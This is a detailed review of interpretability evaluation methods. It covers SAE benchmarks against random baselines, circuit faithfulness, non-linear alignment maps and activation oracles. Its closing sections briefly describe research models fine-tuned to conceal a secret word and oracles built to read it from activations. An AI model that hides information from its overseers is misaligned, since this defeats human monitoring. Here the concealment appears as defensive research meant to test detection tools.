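Korznikov and colleagues tested statistical significance in 30 comparisons, covering two SAE designs, three layers from two language models, and five versions of the baselines. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 on one-latent probing, and 20 on causal editing. Each SAE was trained only three times, so the lack of a significant difference in the other comparisons doesn't establish that the scores are equal. The abstract's claim that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is therefore too strong.

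The soft-frozen decoder's auto-interpretability score is 0.88 in the paper's text and 0.87 in its abstract. The test set for each latent had 50 passages that activate it and 50 that don't, so guessing would score 0.5. The high score is not surprising, since the benchmark uses only the encoder, which was trained normally in this baseline. The frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7, so auto-interpretability is sensitive to a random encoder.

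Even so, the random encoder unexpectedly produced a latent that fires on the names of sports teams. Korznikov and colleagues attribute such cases to the size of the dictionary, since a few of its tens of thousands of random directions will happen to line up with almost any concept. This especially affects sparse probing, which searches the whole dictionary for the best latent before training the probe.

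The original benchmark suite could not have shown this because it did not include a random SAE. Karvonen and colleagues compared sparse probing on SAE latents with probing on individual dimensions of the raw activations. This baseline scored 0.65 on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, so the frozen decoder, at 0.692, would have beaten it too.

### Breaking an autoencoder after training

Chanin, who is also one of the creators of SAEBench, started with a published SAE for the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. It had 16,384 latents and an L0 of about 125. He made two damaged versions:

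- In the permuted decoder, he shuffled the decoder directions among the latents. Every latent still fires exactly when it did before, but it now adds another latent's direction.
- In the random SAE, he replaced the weights with random ones and tuned a single firing threshold until the L0 matched the original's.

He ran six benchmarks on each version with three different seeds. One of them, sae-probes, is a variant of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. To save compute, he used fewer datasets or latents than usual for some benchmarks, so the scores can be compared with each other but not with published ones.

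| Benchmark | Trained | Permuted decoder | Random, same L0 | Trained minus random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 | 0.114 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 | 0.136 |
| Auto-interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 | 0.096 |
| RAVEL (causal editing) | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 | 0.406 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 | 0.210 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.044 |

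The permuted decoder scored the same as the intact one on the first three benchmarks, within the noise between runs, because these benchmarks don't use the decoder. An SAE could have the wrong decoder direction for every latent and still get an excellent score on all three.

RAVEL and SCR scores fell sharply. Chanin says TPP scores did too, but the evidence for this is weaker because the trained SAE's TPP score of 0.046 had a standard deviation of 0.029 across the three runs.

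The random SAE scored lower than the trained one on all six benchmarks, so they all detect it by a simple pass-or-fail standard. But on some benchmarks, the random SAE's score is still high. In sparse probing, where guessing scores 0.5, the trained SAE is 0.358 above chance and the random SAE is 0.244 above, about two thirds as much. Without a baseline, a reader could reasonably think the random SAE's score of 0.744 came from a mediocre but working SAE.

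The auto-interpretability floor is 0.694, close to the 0.71 accuracy a scorer can get on this benchmark by rejecting every passage. The trained SAE scores less than 0.1 above the floor.

That leaves only a narrow range of scores for comparing trained SAEs with one another. Chanin reran the benchmarks on a fixed SAE with new seeds and estimated that two single-run scores must differ by at least 0.012 on five-latent probing, or 0.016 on auto-interpretability, for the difference to be reliable. The gap between the random and trained SAEs is only about nine times that minimum for probing and six times for auto-interpretability. These multiples are rough because the noise estimates come from a larger SAE and the usual benchmark settings.

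### Why causal editing seems to give opposite results

On causal editing, the soft-frozen decoder scored slightly higher than a trained SAE, but the permuted decoder's score dropped sharply. The same benchmark seems insensitive to a random decoder in one study and very sensitive to it in the other.

The damage was different, however, because in Korznikov and colleagues' baselines the rest of the SAE trained around the frozen part. If a latent's decoder direction is random but fixed, the encoder can still learn when adding that direction improves the reconstruction. Chanin permuted the SAE only after training, when nothing could adapt to the change, so the latent for French cities might now add the direction for past-tense verbs. An edit that relies on such latents will miss the fact it was meant to change and probably corrupt others. That would explain why the score fell well below 0.5, which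 is roughly what an edit that changed nothing would get.

The soft-frozen decoder is also much less random than its name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any of its directions being able to match a given feature exactly is below 10⁻³¹⁵. But a direction doesn't need to match a feature exactly to be useful. Let r be a starting direction and u a feature direction at right angles to it, both of length 1. The constraint allows training to move r to

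d = 0.8r + 0.6u

which has a cosine of 0.8 with r and 0.6 with u. In Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space, two random directions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02, so nearly every feature is close to a right angle to nearly every starting direction. A soft-frozen direction can therefore learn to point a long way towards any feature.

If this freedom explains the good editing score, the score should fall as the constraint tightens. Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter constraints. The last row below shows their fully frozen decoder, with the same kind of uniformly random starting directions. The second column gives the largest cosine similarity that a direction can reach with a feature perpendicular to its starting value.

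| Minimum cosine with start | Largest cosine with feature | Probing, 1 latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Korznikov and colleagues describe the scores in the first three rows as largely stable. With the fourth row included, causal editing falls at every step and ends far below the trained SAE's 0.720, while probing shows no trend. We would expect this if causal editing depends on the decoder directions and probing doesn't. The two studies therefore agree. Causal editing is sensitive to a random decoder, and the soft-frozen decoder does well because it has learned a lot.

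Layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B is also the only layer where these causal editing scores are informative. On layer 19 of the same model and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, every SAE scored between 0.48 and 0.53, whether trained or frozen. One SAE with a frozen decoder on Llama had failed completely, with an explained variance of zero and a probing accuracy of 0.5, yet it scored 0.485 on causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE of the same design. The near-equal scores on these two layers are not evidence of what training adds, because the trained SAEs scored barely higher than one that had failed.

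### Benchmarks that fall when the autoencoder improves

SCR and TPP did well on Chanin's perturbation test, scoring both of his damaged SAEs near zero, but they did badly on his other tests.

He trained four SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and ran the benchmarks on snapshots taken during training. With 50 or more latents removed, both TPP and SCR scores fell over training for all four SAEs. At the standard setting of ten latents, TPP rose slightly, but SCR still fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens.

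Chanin treats this as a clear fault in the benchmarks. It could also be a fault in the SAEs. Training optimizes reconstruction and sparsity, and an SAE might improve at both while getting worse at keeping concepts in separate latents. Comparing snapshots can't show which explanation is right, because nobody knows how well each snapshot separates the language model's real concepts.

The synthetic benchmark avoids that problem. Chanin trained 35 SAEs, each with 4,096 latents, on data from 16,384 known features. He also built an "oracle" as a positive control. Its decoder directions are the 4,096 most frequent true features, and its latents are their exact activations. At SCR's standard setting, the oracle scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, even though every SCR task used features that the oracle represents perfectly.

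Across the trained SAEs, SCR's correlation with how well the decoder matched the true features was +0.65 with ten latents removed and −0.64 with 500. Choosing the SAE with the highest score at the larger setting would therefore tend to give a worse one. TPP at its standard setting had a correlation of −0.03. Its correlation was higher, +0.42, on the tasks Chanin had included as a negative control, which were about rarer features that the SAEs had no room to represent. He recommends against using either benchmark. The results also weaken Karvonen and colleagues' odd finding that autoencoders for a random language model beat those for a trained one on TPP.

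Sparse probing did much better. For features that the SAEs had room to represent, its correlation with decoder quality was between +0.48 and +0.87, depending on the task and the number of latents. This is surprising because sparse probing never uses the decoder. The likely reason is that normal training improves the encoder and decoder together. Sparse probing can therefore be a useful guide to decoder quality among normally trained SAEs, but it can still miss a scrambled decoder. It would be risky to rely on it for a new design that trains the two halves differently.

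It also stops distinguishing between SAEs near the top of its range. With 16 latents, almost every trained SAE scored above 0.99 on single-feature tasks, although the average cosine between their decoder directions and the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Auto-interpretability and RAVEL have not been validated this way, because they need real text or a real language model.

The benchmarks are even worse at distinguishing SAEs that differ only slightly, which most researchers developing new designs need to do. Chanin trained four variants of one design three times each and found that the rankings from different benchmarks had an average correlation of only 0.08. On several benchmarks, including one-latent sparse probing, a different variant scored best in each of the three training runs.

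### Is the metric at fault, or the autoencoder?

When a damaged SAE scores as well as an intact one, what the result shows depends on whether we know how good the damaged SAE is. We know that an SAE with a permuted decoder is bad, because its latents add the wrong directions. A benchmark that scores it as highly as the intact SAE therefore can't support any claim about what those latents do to the language model. Either the metric is at fault, or a researcher has read more into it than it measures. Auto-interpretability was meant to measure only how well a description predicts when a latent fires, and permuting the decoder doesn't change when latents fire.

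Scores from the frozen baselines are harder to interpret because these baselines are partly trained. If a frozen baseline scores nearly as well as the fully trained SAE, the benchmark may be insensitive, the SAE may have learned little of value, or the baseline may have learned nearly as much as the SAE. The last explanation fits best for the soft-frozen decoder on causal editing.

The strongest evidence against the SAEs themselves is the synthetic experiment, where Korznikov and colleagues could count the recovered features directly. It has limits too, since the features were independent and one design did much better than the others. Another reason for doubt is that, in earlier work Chanin cites, only about 30% of an SAE's features reappeared when it was retrained with a different seed. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) recommends measuring this stability alongside auto-interpretability,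 because latents from a random language model can get good auto-interpretability scores without reappearing across seeds.

Korznikov and colleagues changed their conclusion between versions. In the February abstract, they wrote that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". In the ICML abstract, they wrote that current metrics are "insufficient to certify" that SAEs have learned meaningful features. Heap and colleagues also moved from faulting the autoencoders to faulting the metrics. In both cases the later wording fits the evidence better, because failing to beat a baseline on an insensitive benchmark is not evidence that an SAE has learned nothing.

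Other tasks show a much larger benefit from training. In *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026) used SAE latents to match items across different notations, such as the same theorem written for two proof assistants, Lean and HOL Light. They compared the items' latent activations, giving more weight to latents that fire rarely. Their score is the average of 1/rank, where rank is the correct match's position in the list of candidates, so a perfect score is 1. The trained SAE scored 0.898, and a random dictionary with the same width and sparsity scored 0.349.

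The trained SAE scored higher than the random dictionary on every task, but often by a smaller margin. For Lean and Isabelle, whose notations look similar, the trained SAE scored 0.961 and the random dictionary 0.865. A random dictionary preserves much of the surface similarity between inputs, so it does well when that similarity is enough to find the match. The trained SAE's lead therefore depends heavily on how much more the task requires.

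The matching compares all the latents at once, so these results show that a trained dictionary is useful as a whole. Researchers who label or steer a single latent need that latent to be meaningful by itself. Korznikov and colleagues make this distinction when they consider the objection that SAEs might learn useful groups of latents instead of useful individual ones. Yang and colleagues give good evidence of useful groups, but a dictionary could pass their test even if many of its individual latents were hard to interpret.

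## Circuits and causal alignments found in random networks

Most of the scores so far depend on what someone can read from a network's activations. Intervention tests instead change the activations and check whether the network's output changes as an explanation predicts. These tests should be harder to pass with a wrong explanation, since changing something the network never uses doesn't affect its output. But researchers have found explanations that pass in random networks, and incompatible explanations that pass in the same trained network.

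### Circuits and faithfulness

A circuit is a small part of a network that supposedly carries out one task. In a language model, its components are usually attention heads, which move information between words, and MLP blocks, which process each word's activations separately. An edge joins two components when one takes the other's output as input. To test a circuit, researchers keep its edges intact and disable the rest, either by setting the activations they carry to zero or by replacing them with activations from a corrupted prompt that lacks the information needed for the task.

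Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit's output then matches the full model's. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over prompts:

divergence = Σ_y p_model(y) · log [p_model(y) / p_circuit(y)]

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, Anna and Ben, and the full model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. A circuit that gives 0.7 and 0.3 has a divergence of 0.03 from the full model, where zero is a perfect match. One that gives 0.51 and 0.49 has a divergence of 0.18. Both circuits prefer Anna, so a score that only counts correct answers would be the same for both.

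Another option is to put the circuit's task performance on a scale from the empty circuit, with every edge disabled, to the full model:

normalized score = (circuit − empty circuit) / (full model − empty circuit)

A circuit scores 0.9 if its performance is 2.7, the full model's is 3.0 and the empty circuit's is 0. Like loss recovered, this score becomes unstable in a random network, where the empty circuit performs about as well as the full model.

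If a random network's output hardly differs between the normal and corrupted prompts, every circuit in it has a divergence near zero, including the empty circuit. Comparisons with circuits from random networks should therefore include the empty circuit's score.

### Why beating random edges is a weak test

Makou and colleagues studied a copying task. The prompt contains five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and the model should continue with the target. They found circuits with ACDC, an algorithm that removes an edge whenever doing so changes the model's output by less than a set threshold. They ran it three times for each combination of five Pythia models and five sets of words, which gave 75 circuits. Four of the sets differed in how common their words were.

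Each circuit was compared with 100 random sets of the same number of edges and beat all of them. The Monte Carlo formula therefore gives each circuit a p-value of 1/101, or about 0.01. But the random sets didn't have to be connected, and a circuit needs an unbroken path to carry information from the prompt to the output.

Copying needs a path of at least three edges, from the input to a head that looks at the previous word, then to a head that finds the earlier match, then to the output. The chance that a random set contains one particular three-edge path is roughly the cube of the share of edges kept:

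| Model | Edges kept by ACDC | Chance of containing a given three-edge path | Edge overlap between repeat runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 30.9% | 1 in 34 | 0.80 |
| Pythia-160M | 12.3% | 1 in 540 | 0.59 |
| Pythia-410M | 4.4% | 1 in 12,000 | 0.45 |
| Pythia-1B | 9.1% | 1 in 1,300 | 0.48 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.8% | 1 in 46,000 | 0.39 |

A model may have several suitable paths, which improves these odds, but most random sets in the larger models probably contain no working route. Beating them shows that ACDC found a connected route, which its pruning method makes likely anyway. Even edges chosen for their importance can fail to form a working route. EAP-IG, which scores edges individually and keeps the highest-scoring ones, recovered only 2–15% of the larger models' accuracy with circuits as big as ACDC's, while ACDC recovered 79–99%. Makou and colleagues point out that such methods can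 return disconnected edges.

Random circuits that do connect the input to the output would be a harder baseline. Another would be to run the same search on randomized networks, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends. That paper credits Shi and others (2024) with the closest existing version of this kind of testing for circuits. Makou and colleagues cite the same work and another 2024 study as evidence that many published circuits fail strict tests of whether they are both sufficient and necessary for the task. Their own circuits did well on necessity. Removing the circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 of the 75 cases and left at most one correct answer out of 225 in the other six.

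Scores also depend on which edges the test leaves working. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of any component in the circuit, including edges that the search rejected. Makou and colleagues found that this raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. A high score from such a test may come from a much larger circuit than the paper's diagram shows.

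### Different circuits with the same score

The last column of the table gives the edges shared by two circuits as a fraction of all the edges in either one. For Pythia-1.4B, this overlap was only 39% between two runs on equally common words and 37% between runs on words from different frequency bands. One might conclude from the slightly lower figure that the model copies rare and common words differently.

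Makou and colleagues tested this by taking the edges common to all five sets of words and adding those found for only one set. If the added edges were specialized, they should have helped mainly with that set. But the average gain on the other sets was 81% to 97% as large as the gain on that set, depending on the model. As a positive control, they trained small transformers to follow two rules that used different components, and their method detected the difference. The copying result is therefore unlikely to be due to the test being unable to detect specialization.

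Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, deliberately searched for dissimilar circuits. Their task was indirect object identification, in which a model reads a prompt such as "Anna and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave the bag to" and should answer "Anna". They added a penalty for reusing edges from an earlier circuit and found two circuits in GPT-2, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that were both 100% accurate with everything else set to zero. The circuits shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of all those in either one. GPT-2 has about 32,500 edges in this scheme, so two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. The overlap is therefore about twice what chance would produce, although they call it close to chance.

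Counting edges also exaggerates how different the circuits are. The circuits from 20 runs had only 11 edges in common, but those 11 alone were over 90% accurate. Three of them, running from the input through the first MLP block and one attention head to the output, reached 86.7%. When Chen and colleagues removed these three edges from the circuits they had found, average accuracy fell to 52.3%, about chance. When they excluded the three edges from the search, they found no circuit above 80%.

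They still argue that the three edges are dispensable, because they found accurate circuits without them after splitting the task into its two sentence patterns. This is weak evidence, because the split makes the task much easier. When the second person named is always the giver, the answer is always the first name, so a circuit can get every prompt right without working out who gave what to whom.

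The three-edge circuit also gives a reason to doubt accuracy as a measure of faithfulness. Its attention head gets no input to determine where it attends, so it averages over all the words and counts the repeated name twice. If the head lowers the probability of the names it reads, it lowers the repeated name's probability more, which leaves the other name as the more likely answer. The circuit may therefore get the right answer by counting names, whether or not the full model works that way.

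Circuits differ less when the search scores them more strictly. Chen and colleagues ran another search method, Edge Pruning, with two objectives. The two least similar circuits shared 6% of their edges when the objective rewarded only the right answer, and 34% when it rewarded matching the full model's probabilities for every word.

### Two pathways, three perfect circuits

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* works through a network small enough to show exactly why faithfulness can't always identify one circuit. The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1:

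A = X, B = X, Y = A or B

There are four possible circuits, and any node outside the circuit is set to 0. Each cell in the table gives the output when X is 0, then when X is 1:

| Circuit | No intervention | A set to 1 | B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Neither node | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| A only | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| B only | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| A and B | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

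Without interventions, three circuits match the full network perfectly. Preferring the smallest doesn't single one out, because "A only" and "B only" are the same size. Swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged, so no preference that treats the two nodes alike can choose between these two circuits. Setting single nodes to 1 rules out both, because each gives the wrong output when the node it omits is set to 1. Only the circuit with both nodes is right in every column.

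Adding interventions can rule out perfect explanations but can't create new ones, so more tests are always at least as informative. But in this example we already know which nodes to set. In a large network, backup pathways may become active only in some contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions would reveal them.

According to Makou and colleagues, a 2025 study by Méloux and others found the same ambiguity on a larger scale. The researchers trained small networks on Boolean functions and searched exhaustively for valid explanations. They found multiple error-free circuits, multiple interpretations of a single circuit, and multiple algorithms that fitted the same network. These numbers grew dramatically with network size. Méloux's later paper, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, adds that such studies found incompatible explanations even for random networks.

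### Interchange-intervention accuracy

Setting A to 1 gives it the value it would have had with a different input. Researchers call this an interchange intervention, and they use it to test whether a network follows a particular algorithm. For the task with Anna and Ben, the algorithm might first work out whether the giver is the first person named. If so, it answers with the second name, and otherwise with the first. The test for one pair of prompts goes as follows:

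1. Take a base prompt, "Anna and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave the bag to", and a source prompt, "Carla and David had lunch. Carla gave the bill to".
2. Run the network on both, and transform the activations at one layer with an alignment map, which reserves some coordinates for the algorithm's variable.
3. Copy those coordinates from the source to the base, reverse the transformation, and let the network finish.
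4. Make the same swap in the algorithm. In the source prompt, the giver comes first, so the algorithm now answers the base prompt with "Ben".

Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of pairs for which the network gives the algorithm's answer. A network that does this for 87 of 100 pairs scores 0.87.

Researchers need an alignment map because a network rarely stores a variable in one neuron. They usually train the map to make the network's outputs agree with the algorithm's, while keeping the network's weights fixed. A high score may therefore reflect what the map has learned instead of what the network does. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) investigates how serious this problem can be.

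### How a map can do the network's work

Sutter and colleagues prove that any algorithm for a task can be perfectly aligned with any network, provided the map can be as complex as necessary and five assumptions hold:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activation vector that makes the network give it.
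- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to assign one to each of the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

They also prove that the second assumption holds with probability one for transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding.

Suppose the map turns each activation vector into two numbers, u for the algorithm's variable and r for everything else. Since every input has its own activation vector, the map can give every input its own u and its own r. Copying u from the source prompt to the base prompt then creates a pair, (u_source, r_base), that no real prompt produces. Running the map in reverse turns this pair into an activation vector, but the network's normal behaviour doesn't determine which one.

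The map can therefore output a vector that makes the network give the answer the algorithm requires, since u identifies the source prompt and r identifies the base prompt. In effect, the map carries out the algorithm, and the network only turns the vector into a word.

The fifth assumption excludes networks that fail the task from the theorem. The assumption is necessary because, without an intervention, the map and its inverse cancel out and the network has to give the right answer on its own. But interchange-intervention accuracy counts only runs with an intervention. When the source and base prompts differ, the map can create an artificial vector every time, so even a network that can't do the task could get a perfect score. The theorem doesn't guarantee this, but the experiments show that it happens.

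### Trained and random networks

Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of map. The identity map leaves the activations unchanged, and the search is for the best individual neurons. The linear map, which is the standard method, can rotate or reflect the activations. The non-linear map is a reversible neural network.

They first trained small three-layer networks to take four vectors and determine whether two statements, "the first two vectors are equal" and "the last two are equal", are both true or both false. With linear maps, the score for an algorithm that checks each equality separately dropped substantially in the third layer, as an earlier study had found. This suggests that the later layers no longer store the two results separately. With non-linear maps, that evidence disappeared because the score was nearly perfect at every layer. The most complex non-linear map also scored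 over 80% on networks with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%.

They then tested the algorithm for indirect objects on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest models learned the task, but non-linear maps reached 100% on randomly initialized models of every size. On the two small models, these maps did slightly worse after full training than before. For the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage of training, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. Linear maps approached a perfect score only at the end of training.

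A low score is ambiguous too, because the theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists but not that anyone can find it. No map scored much above 50% for one of the equality-task algorithms, which stores the first vector and does everything else in one step. With 1,000 training examples, the non-linear map fitted over 99% of them, but with 1.28 million it fitted no more than 55%, presumably because it was too small to memorize so many. The maps also failed for one of five retrained versions of the 410-million-parameter model, even though that version had learned the task. Sutter and colleagues suspect that they hadn't trained the map well enough.

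### Restrict the map, or make it generalize

One response is to allow only linear maps, much as researchers limit a probe's capacity to memorize. Sutter and colleagues provide good evidence for this in what amounts to a positive control. They used a task with three true-or-false facts, a, b and c, and two algorithms that always give the same answer:

(a and b) or (b and c) = b and (a or c)

They trained one network to store the intermediate results of the algorithm on the left, and another to store those of the one on the right. At the layer that stored these results, linear maps gave the correct algorithm a perfect score and the wrong one about 0.75 in the first network and 0.65 in the second. With non-linear maps, both algorithms scored about the same, so the score no longer showed which one the network used.

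However, a linear map whose swaps had no effect would still score 0.5, because the swap changed the right answer in only half of the test cases. A score of 0.75 for the wrong algorithm is well above that. On the indirect-object task, linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task. Earlier studies had also found above-chance scores on random models.

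The restriction also assumes that networks store variables linearly, which Sutter and colleagues admit they can't formally justify. They cite evidence of variables stored in other ways, such as the days of the week arranged in a circle. A linear map can still capture this circle by isolating the flat plane it lies in. But it would miss variables stored in a truly curved or tangled form, and the network would appear not to use them.

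The other response is to test the map on a new kind of input. In the main experiments, no sentence appeared in both the training and test sets, but the same names could. When Sutter and colleagues tested with names that were not in the training set, they could no longer align the random 410-million-parameter model, even with a non-linear map. The trained model still scored 100% with a non-linear map and reasonably high with a linear one. Apparently, the maps for the random model depended on particular names, while those for the trained model relied on something that applied to any name.

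This is the clearest separation between trained and random networks in the paper, but it comes from one layer of one model on one task. Testing on fresh examples of the same kind is not enough to separate them, since random networks still scored over 80% in the equality task, where the test vectors were random numbers that the map had never seen. The test with new names also covered only one algorithm, so it can't show whether a map for a wrong algorithm would fail to generalize on a trained network.

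## Descriptions of activations when the activations are withheld

A flexible alignment map can perform the computation it is supposed to find in a network, and the risk is greater when the interpretability tool is a language model. In activation verbalization, one model (the verbalizer) receives activations from another (the target) and describes them or answers questions about them. The verbalizer can also use information from its own training, so a correct answer may not have come from the target. Researchers test for this by withholding the activations or by using activations that shouldn't contain the answer.

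### How a language model reads activations

Researchers save the target's activations at one layer as it processes some text. They then give the verbalizer a question containing a placeholder token and insert a saved activation at the placeholder. The verbalizer is often a copy of the target, because two copies represent information in similar ways.

The main methods differ in how the verbalizer learns to use this input:

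- Patchscopes and SelfIE usually need no training. In the versions that *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) compares, Patchscopes fills one placeholder and SelfIE copies the same activation into five.
- Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) fine-tunes the verbalizer on LatentQA, a set of questions and answers about activations.
- Activation oracles get broader training. *Activation Oracles* (2025) used questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text's properties, and the task of predicting up to 20 tokens before or after the activations.
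- Natural language autoencoders need no labelled answers. A verbalizer describes an activation, a second model reconstructs the activation from the description, and both train to make the reconstruction accurate.

If a question has a known answer, researchers usually check whether the output contains it. They use language models to grade more open-ended answers. They commonly score natural language autoencoders by explained variance, as they do sparse autoencoders. A high value doesn't prove that a description contains information beyond the input text. The target model computed its activations from that text, so a description that merely repeated it could also allow a good reconstruction.

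### Benchmarks that need only the text

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested whether verbalizers reveal anything that can't be learned from the target's input. They used Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B, each as both target and verbalizer, on six kinds of factual question from earlier verbalization studies. For example, the target might process a text about the United States, and the verbalizer would have to name the country's currency. For comparison, they gave the same model the text and the question without the activations.

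An answer counted as correct if it appeared in the first 20 tokens of the output. These are the accuracies for Llama:

| Question | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Food's country | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Product's company | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Star's constellation | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
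| Average | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |

For Ministral, the averages were 0.61 for LIT, 0.27 for Patchscopes and 0.68 for text only.

Li and colleagues conclude that neither method outperforms the text-only baseline. This is true on average, but LIT did significantly better on both athlete questions with Llama. Part of this lead may come from the scoring rule, since LIT trains the verbalizer to answer briefly and the text-only model may not reach its answer within 20 tokens. The rule for Patchscopes was more generous, because the method produced one output for each layer of the verbalizer and a correct answer in any of them counted.

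The verbalizers evidently used the activations, because they were not given the text. But a verbalizer that recovers "United States" from the activations can supply "dollar" from its own weights. The benchmark can show that the target's activations identify the country, but not that they contain its currency.

### Text inversion

A verbalizer does text inversion when it recovers the prompt from the activations and answers from the recovered text. To test whether this could explain the scores, Li and colleagues trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct text from layer 15 activations. They then gave an ordinary Llama model the reconstructed text and the question.

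With activations from every token, this procedure averaged 0.64, the same as LIT. With a single token's activation, the reconstructions were worse and the best average fell to about 0.3, compared with 0.38 for Patchscopes. When the verbalizer was also limited to layer 15, LIT still scored higher than inversion on athletes' positions (0.68 to 0.58) and sports (0.83 to 0.76), although the paper says that inversion always scores higher under that limit.

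The experiment shows that text inversion is enough to get most of these scores, but no score on this benchmark could show whether verbalizers actually work this way.

### Facts that only the target has learned

Li and colleagues therefore built PersonaQA, a set of 72 fictional people with six attributes each, such as country and favourite food. They fine-tuned the target on biographies and interviews of these people, so that it learned facts the verbalizer had never encountered. The target then processed "My name is" followed by a person's name, and the verbalizer answered questions about that person.

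There were three versions. In the plausible version, a name fits its attributes, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. The shuffled version reassigns the attributes, and Aziz comes from France and likes skiing. The fantasy version invents everything, including countries such as Veloria and sports such as Zephyrball. The table gives average accuracy over the six attributes for Llama:

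| Version | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Shuffled | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Fantasy | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

On the country question alone, LIT scored 0.72 on the plausible version and 0.03 on the shuffled one. Shuffling removes the link between names and countries, so the drop suggests that LIT mostly inferred the country from the name instead of reading it from the target. Even when the target had learned the shuffled facts, the verbalizers' answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones. Most of Patchscopes' remaining 0.12 came from sports and board games, where few answers are common and its many attempts make a lucky match likely.

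The zeros are harder to interpret. The target could recall most of the invented facts when prompted for them, but it may not compute someone's favourite drink while processing only their name. Li and colleagues trained a linear probe on activations from a larger fantasy set with at most ten possible answers per attribute. It scored between 0.18 and 0.38, while random guessing among ten answers would score 0.10. The activations may therefore have contained little for a verbalizer to find.

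Li and colleagues got a clearer result by reversing the roles. They trained the verbalizer on the invented people and used an ordinary Llama model, which had never been trained on them, as the target. LIT averaged 0.27 and Patchscopes 0.37. Some of the correct answers may be lucky guesses from a short list, but none of the invented facts can have come from the target.

### How AObench deals with text inversion

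*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., June 2026) released AObench, a suite of 11 evaluations designed to be robust to text inversion where possible. One evaluation gives the oracle activations from identical tokens that followed different earlier text, and checks whether its answers differ. For example, the tokens might be "so the answer is", once after a geometry problem and once after a question about cooking. An oracle that recovered only those four words would give the same answer both times.

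This test rules out only a narrow form of text inversion. Activations also carry information about earlier text, so an oracle could recover the geometry problem and answer from that. Other evaluations protect against text inversion by requiring the oracle to report something the text never states, such as a secret word that the target has learned to conceal, or the answer the target would give if interrupted while reasoning. But in one evaluation, the oracle has to report the numbers in an equation from that same equation's activations, which it could do by text inversion alone.

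A stricter control is to train a second oracle on the same task but give it the text instead of the activations. Bauer and colleagues tried this once, early in the project, and the two oracles performed similarly. They mention the result only in a footnote and don't consider it strong evidence. They suggest the text-only oracle might work because it is a copy of the target and can compute the same activations from the text. If the result held on every task, oracles that read activations would be no better than text-only ones for monitoring, but they could still show whether a particular activation contains some piece of information.

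Comparisons with text can also be unfair to the oracle. When asked to explain why a model was about to change its line of reasoning, an oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50. With about 20 activations, it matched a model that had the full text, and with 50 it did better. On a test for sycophancy, an oracle's accuracy was 0.50, which is chance, but its AUROC was 0.83. It answered "No" by default, and the information showed up only in how strongly it preferred "No" to "Yes".

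### Activations from unrelated prompts

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B, called targets, to keep one of five words secret (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book). "Cooperative" targets gave clues when asked, while "strict" ones learned to refuse. The researchers then asked an activation oracle trained only on the original Qwen3-8B to name the word from the activations of the target's reply.

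The oracle named the exact word 93% of the time when cooperative targets gave a hint, but 0% of the time in every case Bersia and Gaintseva scored with an unrelated prompt, such as "What is 15 times 27?" The oracle therefore wasn't reaching 93% by favouring these five words whatever the input.

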